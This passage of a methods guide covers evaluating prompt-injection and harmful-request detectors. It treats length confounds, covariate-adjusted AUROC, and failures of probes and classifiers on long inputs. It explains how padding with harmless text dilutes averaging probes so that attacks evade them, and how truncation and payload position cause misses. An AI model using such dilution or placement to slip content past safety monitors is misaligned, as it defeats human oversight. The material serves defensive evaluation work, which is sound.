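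A separate table of their results is hard to reconcile with these figures. It lists AUROCs against clean steps of 0.440 and 0.558 for the harmless texts and 0.705 and 0.771 for the attacks. If the same probes produced both sets of figures, the harmless texts would score about as high as clean steps and lower than the attacks. According to the accompanying text, a probe trained on banner attacks scored the harmless texts, which could explain the discrepancy, but the table suggests otherwise. The safest reading is that there is no sign that the probes score malicious text higher than harmless text of similar length.

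Banners add no tokens, so testing on them removes the length cue. Li and colleagues trained a probe on the two kinds of text attack and tested it on banners, where its AUROC was 0.512 (interval 0.399 to 0.618). A probe that had learned a general representation of malicious instructions should have done better. However, the switch from text to images could also make a probe that relies on content fail.

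### Adjusting for length without bands

Within a wide band, attacks can still be longer than clean prompts. If the clean prompts in a band have 500, 550, 650 and 750 tokens and the attacks have 600, 700, 800 and 900, ranking by length gives an AUROC of 0.81 inside the band. Running the length-only baseline within each band is a simple way to check for this, since its AUROC should be close to 0.50. Narrower bands reduce the problem but contain fewer prompts.

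Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, developed a way to adjust a medical test's ROC curve for a covariate, such as age, without using bands. An ROC curve plots the detection rate against the FPR at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. The ordinary curve applies the same threshold to everyone, while the adjusted curve sets the threshold separately for each value of the covariate to keep the FPR the same at every value. One of their examples is the blood test for prostate cancer, which measures a protein whose level rises with age. Men with the cancer tend to be older than men without it, so part of the test's apparent accuracy is due to age.

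For a detector, the calculation has three steps:

1. Using only the clean prompts, estimate how the distribution of scores depends on length.
2. For each attack, find the share of clean prompts of the same length that it would outscore.
3. Average these shares over all attacks. The result is the adjusted AUROC.

Suppose an attack of 620 tokens outscores 90% of all clean prompts but only 60% of those with about 620 tokens. It contributes 0.60 to the average. When the FPR is held at 1% for every length, the detection rate is the share of attacks that outscore at least 99% of clean prompts of their own length.

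With discrete bands, the adjusted AUROC is the average of the band AUROCs, weighted by the number of attacks in each band. In the first example it is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.50. If a detector works much better on some lengths than on others, this average hides the difference, so the team should also report the AUROC for each band. *Nonparametric Covariate Adjustment for Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (Yao, Craiu and Reiser, 2009) gives a way to estimate the AUROC at any chosen value of a covariate such as length. The R package *ROCnReg* (2020) can estimate the adjusted ROC curve.

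The method can't compensate for missing data. If no clean prompt is longer than 1,000 tokens, the adjusted result for longer attacks depends entirely on the statistical model. Janes and Pepe's standard error formulas also assume independent observations. When prompts are related, the team should resample whole documents and repeat all three steps on each resample.

Padding makes the length distributions equal but doesn't replace the adjustment. Janes and Pepe point out that when researchers match healthy subjects to patients on a covariate and then pool the data, the ROC curve is too low. The middle row of the earlier table shows this on a small scale, with a pooled AUROC of 0.70 instead of 0.72. The padded test should therefore still compare prompts of similar length.

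### Subtracting length from the score

Another common remedy is to regress the scores on length and subtract the predicted part. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, do this for some misleading features in models that predict which texts people prefer. They strip other features from the text, and if a feature is present in more than 60% of the data, they fit models within levels of it, such as deciles of length.

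The regression for a detector should use only clean prompts. In the first example, the content detector ignores length, but its average output is 0.68 for long prompts and 0.32 for short ones because more of the long prompts are attacks. A regression on all prompts would attribute that difference to length, and subtracting it would lower the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.70. Among clean prompts, the average output is 0.20 in both bands, so a regression on those would correctly leave the scores unchanged.

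Measuring how much the detector's score improves a length-only baseline shows what the detector would add to a system that already uses length, while the adjusted AUROC shows how well the detector separates prompts of equal length. Janes and Pepe illustrate the difference with a marker and a covariate that are both good classifiers and have a correlation of 0.9. From their figures, the AUROC is 0.86 for either one alone and for the best combination of the two. At a fixed value of the covariate, the marker's AUROC is 0.60. Janes and Pepe note that either the improvement or the adjusted AUROC can be high when the other is low.

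Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling for a feature changes what a study measures. If real attacks on a service are longer than its ordinary prompts, length is useful evidence there, and the pooled AUROC correctly describes performance on that mix. The length-adjusted figure matters more for claims that the detector recognises injections, and for any deployment where attackers can adapt.

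### Comparing rows from the same source

Scoring within a length band holds only length roughly constant. Comparing a positive and a negative row from the same cluster holds constant everything the two rows share. Kirin used this within-cluster comparison to test whether the probe on the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning predicts errors or merely detects hard questions.

Every text ends at the same point, before the model states an answer, so the amount of reasoning the probe reads can't reveal the label. The probe's AUROC on the first set of logic questions was 0.758, far above the 0.515 of a baseline that used only the model's confidence in its own words. But questions with long prompts and long proofs are harder, and prompt length and proof length alone gave an AUROC of 0.686.

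Kirin therefore tested difficulty again on 1,164 new questions. The baseline now combined the model's confidence with six facts about the question, including prompt length and proof length. Its AUROC was 0.681, and the probe's was 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, but the interval for the improvement over the baseline included zero (−0.006 to 0.109). The six facts also included which answer option was correct. A developer wouldn't know this for a new question, so the baseline is stronger than any they could deploy.

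Across questions, the probe did no better than simple facts about the question, but it did do better when comparing answers to the same question. Kirin paired correct and wrong answers to the same question, so that difficulty and prompt length were identical within each pair. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. These pairs came from only 43 of 326 test questions, because the model had to answer a question both correctly and wrongly to produce a pair. The result therefore applies only to questions the model answers inconsistently.

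Even this comparison left a cue related to length. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the correct one 78% of the time. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the rest. Nearly all of the conclusions came after the 48 tokens the probe read, so the probe may mainly recognise reasoning that is about to end early. Kirin ran this check after seeing the results. A classifier based on word and character frequencies did about as well as the probe on these pairs, which suggests that the cue is visible in the text.

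For prompt injection, comparing rows from the same source doesn't control for payload length. The injected version of a document is always longer than the clean version, so a detector that measures only length ranks every pair correctly. In the earlier example with documents of 100 to 1,000 tokens, ranking by length gives an AUROC of 0.55 across documents and 1.00 within them. The team should instead compare each injected prompt with a padded prompt from the same document, which holds the host text and total length constant.

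### Rules for length bands

The team should define bands by the total length of the prompt that the detector receives. Bands based on the length of the host document keep a document's versions together, but they can make the length cue stronger. With 50-token payloads, documents of 300 to 400 tokens become injected prompts of 350 to 450, and ranking by length gives an AUROC of 0.875 in that band. In a band of prompts with 300 to 400 tokens in total, ranking by length gives 0.50, because the injected prompts there come from shorter documents.

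The team should set the boundaries between length bands before it scores any test prompts, using lengths from the training data or expected traffic. Otherwise it could move a boundary until a weak result disappears. If the detector has an input limit, that should also be a boundary. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tests three released prompt-injection detectors on inputs cut to 512 tokens, with some attacks placed at the end of a document. If the cut removes the attack from a longer document, the team can't tell from a miss whether the detector would have recognized it.

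Evaluators should count the clusters in each band as well as the rows. If the team divides its 200 injected test prompts equally among four bands, each band has 50 prompts, but they may come from only ten documents. With a detection rate of 90% and a correlation of 0.3 between results from the same document, the margin of error in one band is about 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for the whole test. Adding bands also produces more chance results. With ten independent bands, there is a 40% chance that at least one 95% interval does not contain the true value.

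One document can contribute prompts to two bands. If the boundary is at 500 tokens, a 480-token document supplies clean prompts to the lower band and injected prompts, which are longer, to the upper. Bootstrapping each band separately would treat these versions of the document as unrelated. The team should therefore draw whole documents from the complete test set, as in the cluster bootstrap, and only then sort the drawn prompts into bands. The results for each band and the differences between bands then all come from the same resamples.

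Bands with too little data should show their counts and no estimate. Biswas applies such a rule to a measure of how low a detector scores the attacks it misses, and omits both the measure and its interval when there are fewer than ten misses. Biswas computes the intervals by resampling individual attacks, so they are probably too narrow if several attacks share a host document.

A minimum number of misses makes sense for that measure because it is an average over misses. Applying the same minimum to detection rates would hide the bands where the detector did best. For detection rates, FPRs and AUROCs, the minimum should be a number of documents, set in advance for each class. Ten is reasonable, given how often bootstrap intervals fail to contain the true value with fewer. If a band has enough documents and no misses, the team can report the exact binomial limit based on the number of documents.

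## Testing detectors on contexts longer than their training data

Scores within length bands measure a detector's performance at lengths its training data cover, but they are weak evidence of its performance on much longer inputs. A customer may, for example, use a detector trained on two-page documents to scan a 300-page contract or a whole code repository.

Many detectors score each token or passage separately and then combine the scores into one. When all inputs have about the same length, training and the choice of threshold can compensate for a poor combining rule, so a test on short inputs won't reveal the problem. On much longer inputs, the choice of rule can determine whether the detector works at all.

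### Averaging dilutes the payload

The simplest linear probe averages its token scores. Suppose each token of a 50-token payload scores +4, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags an input if the average is above zero. For an input of n tokens, the average is

(50 · 4 − (n − 50)) / n = 250/n − 1

The average is positive only below 250 tokens. At 1,000 tokens it is −0.75, and at 100,000 it is −0.9975, almost the same as the −1 of clean text. An attacker can therefore evade the probe just by adding harmless text.

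A lower threshold for long inputs helps only up to a point, because real token scores vary. If they vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, the standard deviation of their average is 2/√n, which shrinks more slowly than the gap of 250/n between attacked and clean inputs. The AUROC falls from 0.997 at 1,000 tokens to 0.81 at 10,000 and 0.61 at 100,000. It is likely to be lower on real documents, since some score higher than others throughout, and extra length doesn't remove that difference.

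### The maximum accumulates false alarms

A probe that takes the highest token score avoids dilution, because the payload still scores +4 however much text surrounds it. But every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If one clean token in a million exceeds the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ

which is 0.1% at 1,000 tokens, 9.5% at 100,000 and 63% at a million. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so false alarms tend to come in runs. If each run has ten tokens, runs are a tenth as frequent as single alarms would be, and the FPR at a million tokens is 9.5%. It still rises with length.

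*Defusing Explosive Prompts* measured this rise with a detector that scores windows of 15 words, starting a new window every five words. It flags a document if the highest window score exceeds 0.5. The researchers tested it on slices of real emails, with and without an injected instruction. The predicted FPRs below are based on an assumed 2% chance of a false alarm in each window, independent of the others.

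| Words | Windows in a clean slice | Measured FPR | Predicted FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 4% | 1.0000 |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 30% | 0.9999 |
| 250 | 48 | 58.4% | 62% | 0.9997 |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 86% | 0.9996 |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4% | 98% | 0.9986 |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 100% | 0.9978 |

The formula fits well from 100 words upwards, even though the windows overlap. The AUROC hardly changes, so the detector still ranks injected slices above clean ones of the same length. Only the fixed threshold fails, and a threshold that rises with length can repair that. To keep the FPR of a document with N windows at α, the rate per window must be

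1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

For an overall FPR of 5% across 398 windows, the FPR per window must be about 0.013%. Estimating such a low rate requires a lot of clean text but no attacks.

The same problem appeared on complete documents. A threshold set for an FPR of 5% on company emails (median 200 words) flagged 46% of Wikipedia articles (median 979 words) and 84% of government reports (median 6,690 words). When the researchers cropped every document to 100 words and set the threshold again on emails, the FPR was at most 8.5% for any source. They attribute the difference to the number of windows. Extrapolating from the emails by window count gives an FPR of 26% for Wikipedia and 88% for the reports, so length accounts for the rise on the reports but perhaps not for all of the rise on Wikipedia.

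### Rolling windows and attention weights

A rolling-window probe averages the scores within every stretch of, say, ten tokens and takes the highest average. Suppose a single clean token scores +8 among neighbours that score −1. A probe that uses the maximum score raises a false alarm, but the ten-token average is (8 − 9)/10 = −0.1, which is below the threshold. A 50-token payload whose tokens each score +4 fills some windows completely, so the highest average is +4 in an input of any length. The window must not be much longer than the payload, because a 500-token window would lower that average to −0.5. False alarms can still accumulate as inputs get longer, but mostly from runs of high scores.

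An exponential moving average is a similar compromise. At each token, it takes a weighted average of the new score and its own previous value, and the probe uses the highest value reached. With equal weights, the isolated +8 raises the average to 3.5, so a single token can still cause a false alarm.

An attention probe can reduce dilution by giving payload tokens more weight in the average. If each payload token has 100 times the weight of any other token, the probe in the first example flags the payload in inputs of up to about 20,000 tokens instead of 250. To flag it in an input of 900,000 tokens, the probe would need to give payload tokens about 4,500 times the weight. Training on short inputs does little to encourage such a large difference in weight, so attention weighting may only increase the input length at which dilution makes the probe miss the payload.

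### Splitting long inputs into chunks

Truncating an input to a classifier's limit, such as the 512 tokens in Biswas's study, removes any injected instruction beyond that point. The longest document with an injected instruction in that study had only 206 tokens, so truncation caused none of the misses, but the study tested detection of injected instructions only in short documents.

The alternative is to split the input into chunks and flag it if the classifier flags any chunk. Consecutive chunks should overlap by at least the length of the longest expected payload, so that at least one chunk contains the whole payload. Chunking restores the payload's share of the text, but false alarms accumulate as they do with the maximum. If the FPR is 1% per chunk and false alarms are independent across chunks, an input of 100,000 tokens split into 196 chunks has an 86% chance of a false alarm.

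In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested chunking on language models trained to judge whether a text is safe. They placed harmful and harmless passages in Wikipedia text to make inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. For the longest inputs, splitting them into 256-word chunks raised the average F1 of six such classifiers from 40% to 78%.

That is a large gain in detection, but it is weak evidence about false alarms. About 58% of the test inputs are harmful, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 73%. Chen and colleagues had also removed every Wikipedia passage that any of a set of safety classifiers flagged as unsafe. Ordinary text still contains such passages, so chunking would probably produce more false alarms on it.

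### The Gemini probes on short and long inputs

Kramár and colleagues compared most of these ways of combining scores, using probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained nearly all the probes without long inputs. They also chose each threshold on short validation data, consisting of attacks of fewer than 10,000 tokens and ordinary traffic.

To make long test inputs, they attached public code repositories to short requests. The benign ones average more than 900,000 tokens. They put harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The results for selected detectors are as follows:

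| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short benign traffic flagged | Long benign traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe, switched to the maximum for testing | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
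| Probe trained with the maximum | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Selected probe, attention in rolling windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.01% | 13.42% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

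On short inputs, the probes have similar miss rates and all flag less than 2% of benign traffic. On long inputs, the averaging probes miss nearly every attack, and those that use the maximum catch nearly every attack but flag far too much benign traffic. The two attention probes without long training make this especially clear, since replacing the weighted average with a maximum at test time cut long misses from 88% to zero and raised the FPR from zero to 44%. (In describing their designs, Kramár and colleagues write that attention weighting raises too many false alarms on long inputs, but their table shows the opposite.)

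The 82% FPR is partly due to the choice of threshold. In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds again with a smaller penalty for missed attacks. The same design then flagged 23.40% of long benign traffic and missed only 0.87% of long attacks, but its miss rate on short attacks rose to 18.33%. A separate threshold for long inputs would avoid some of this trade-off. The table gives no AUROCs, so we can't tell from it whether a different threshold would also make the averaging probes usable on long inputs.

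Among the prompted models, Flash and Pro missed no larger a share of long attacks than of short ones, but Flash Lite's miss rate was five times as high on long attacks as on short ones. Reading the whole input therefore doesn't guarantee that a language model will detect long attacks as reliably as short ones.

Training an attention probe on long inputs also solved the long-context problem, but training took 22 times the resources. The hidden states of inputs with up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. The selected probe did about as well when trained only on short inputs.

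A detector can fail on long inputs and still have a good overall score. The attention probe that misses 88% of long attacks has a weighted test error of 3.53%, slightly lower than Flash Lite's 3.71%. The stated weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions and 5 for missed attacks. But the published totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With a weight of 5, the attention probe's error would be about 7.3%.

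The table has no error bars, and Kramár and colleagues give inconsistent counts of long test attacks. Nearly all the published rates are multiples of 1/231 for long attacks and 1/812 for long benign traffic, which suggests that the test sets had those sizes. If so, the selected probe missed 7 of 231 attacks (Wilson interval 1.5% to 6.1%) and Flash missed 14 (3.6% to 9.9%). These intervals overlap, and they would be wider if the same request appears in several positions. The averaging probes fail much too often for chance to explain, but the ranking of the best detectors is uncertain. The rates for the probe trained on long inputs fit neither count, so it may have been tested on a different set.

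### Other detectors by length and position

Chen and colleagues tested 13 safety classifiers, two of them at two strictness settings. The average detection rate fell by about 50 percentage points as contexts grew from 256 to 32,768 words. WildGuard's rate fell from 86% to 0.1%, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's fell only from 84% to 69%. The false positive rate barely changed on average, but the test used filtered Wikipedia text, which makes that result look better than it would on ordinary text.

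Another test separated dilution from length itself by filling the whole input with copies of the harmful passage. Detection fell from 76% to 25% with Wikipedia text around the passage and from 85% to 68% with repeated copies. Dilution therefore causes most of the loss, but length matters as well. In six of the classifiers, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five while the input grew 128-fold, so attention reduced the dilution but did not prevent it.

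*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors of prompt injection on papers, résumés, code reviews and email threads of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. A detector based on DistilBERT, a small language model, flagged every clean document, and one based on a related model, DeBERTa, missed every attack. PIShield flagged no clean documents but missed 13% to 85% of attacks, depending on the type of document. Dilution and accumulation would produce failures at both extremes. But the comparison has no short versions of the same documents, so it can't isolate the effect of length. All the attacks also impersonate an authority, such as a conference committee, and some detectors may not recognise that kind of attack.

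The effect of position depends on the detector and the length of the context. In Chen and colleagues' test, the classifiers detected harmful prompts at the start or end more often than in the middle. The difference was 7 points at 256 words and 31 points at 16,384. At 32,768 words, the end lost much of its advantage, as detection there dropped from 55% to 31%. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) also reports the highest accuracy for instructions at the beginning. Position made almost no difference to the window-based detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*. This is expected, because the detector takes the maximum over separately scored windows, but that test used 100-word hosts.

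How well a detector works can depend on where injections appeared in its training data. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) trained detectors on injections at only the start, middle or end of a text. The detectors worked well at the position used in training and much worse elsewhere, although training on the middle generalised better than training on either end.

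### A grid of lengths and positions

Length and position interact, so varying one at a time can miss a failure. For example, a test that put every payload at the end would have missed the weakness in the middle. The team should therefore test on a grid in which each cell is a combination of length and position.

Suppose the team trained its detector on inputs of up to 1,000 tokens and wants to sell it for inputs of up to 128,000. It could test inputs of 1,000, 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, with the payload at the start, a quarter of the way through, in the middle, at three-quarters and at the end. If it tests one payload from each of its 40 test documents at all 25 combinations of length and position, it needs 1,000 attacks. For clean inputs, the team replaces the payload with a harmless passage of the same length.

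The shortest length is within the training range and serves as a reference. If the detector misses 20% of attacks there, padding can't have caused those misses. The team fixes the threshold before the test and reports the miss rate and FPR for every cell. If it plans to use different thresholds for different lengths, it sets them on separate long clean inputs. The AUROC in each cell shows whether a better threshold could help. When the AUROC is close to 0.5, as under severe dilution, changing the threshold only trades misses for false alarms.

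If 10% of payloads go undetected in a cell, the margin of error with 40 payloads is about 9 percentage points. Differences between cells are usually estimated more precisely, because every cell contains the same payloads. When detection falls with length, Chen and colleagues' repeated-payload test is a useful addition because it separates dilution from other effects of length.

Some detectors are language models that must answer in a fixed format, and long inputs can make them break it. At 32,768 words, 40% of WildGuard's outputs were unusable. Chen and colleagues counted these as wrong answers, which lowered the measured detection rate and raised the FPR. The team should report unusable outputs separately and say what the deployed system does with the inputs that caused them, because blocking those inputs gives a higher detection rate and a higher FPR than letting them through.

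The report should also state the longest length tested and should not claim that the detector works on longer inputs. The attention probe in the earlier example catches the payload at 20,000 tokens but misses it at 21,000. Kramár and colleagues compare inputs below 10,000 tokens with inputs near a million, so their results don't show at what length each probe begins to fail.

*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) also varies how much of the input is harmful and whether the harm is explicit or implied. The amount matters especially for detectors that average over the input, because doubling the length of the harmful text roughly doubles how long the input can be before the signal is too diluted to detect.

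### Clusters created by padding

The grid has 1,000 attacks but only 40 payloads, each of which appears 25 times. The host texts create a second grouping. If the team takes all its padding from eight code repositories, each repository hosts 125 of the attacks. The payload and host groupings cross each other, as documents and reused attack templates do.

Published test sets also contain related prompts. Chen and colleagues use two sets of long attacks, one with 320 prompts and the other with 960, both built from the same 80 harmful goals. The 1,280 prompts therefore provide far less evidence about how a detector performs on new goals than 1,280 prompts with different goals would.

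The number of host texts matters most for the FPR, because a long clean input consists almost entirely of host text. If one of the eight repositories contains security tools with exploit code, it may cause a false alarm in every clean input that uses it, which adds 12.5 percentage points to the FPR. Even if none of the eight causes a false alarm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of repositories that do is 31%. The number of payloads usually matters more for the miss rate. A team with a limited budget should therefore collect many host texts for its clean inputs and many payloads for its attacks.

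Results at different lengths are related too. The team will usually make the 16,000-token host text by cutting off the end of the 64,000-token one. In most language models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the text before it, so a probe gives the shared opening the same token scores in both versions. If the probe's score for a prompt is its highest token score, a false alarm in the shorter version will recur in every longer one.

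The test set must not share payloads or host texts with the training data, or host texts with the data used to set thresholds. Kramár and colleagues removed 1,711 of their 2,147 long attacks because the underlying requests matched short training data. A similarity search on whole inputs would have missed these matches because the request is a tiny fraction of a long prompt. Evaluators therefore need to record a source key for each payload.

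For confidence intervals, the team can resample payloads and host texts separately, as in the pigeonhole bootstrap, and keep every length and position for each selected pair of payload and host text. Because there are only eight host texts, the team should also show the FPR for each one.

### Is padded text a fair test?

Padding a short request with unrelated text produces an input unlike most real long inputs. A contract has one subject throughout, and a malicious conversation may reveal its purpose only over many turns. Padding also leaves an abrupt change of topic around the request, which a detector could learn to recognise. A padded test could therefore be too easy or too hard.

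Chen and colleagues tested how the host text affects detection. Harmful passages were slightly easier to detect in Wikipedia text on a related topic than in random Wikipedia text, by 2 to 4 points on average at each length. In other host texts, detection fell as length increased from 256 to 32,768 words, by 41 points in real conversations, 35 in program code and 33 in Chinese text. The drop with length therefore also occurs outside English Wikipedia, but its size depends on the host text. At the longest length, the classifiers detected 49% of harmful passages in code and 27% in conversations.

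Liu and colleagues found the same extreme error rates on real documents as on generated ones, although they still had to insert the attacks. Many-shot jailbreaks are naturally long because they contain many harmful example exchanges followed by a request. Dilution should matter less in these prompts, yet the average detection rate of Chen and colleagues' six classifiers fell from 93% on the shortest to 39% on the longest. Some of that drop came from failures to answer in the required format, since one classifier gave unusable outputs on 88% of these prompts.

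False alarms are easier to measure realistically, because long benign documents are common. The government reports in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* are real documents at their original length, so the 84% FPR on them can't be an effect of padding. The team can use real long inputs from its intended customers to measure the FPR, and padded inputs to measure how the miss rate changes with length. If it can collect even a few dozen real long attacks, it should report them separately. A much higher miss rate on those than on padded inputs of similar length would suggest that the padded test is too easy.
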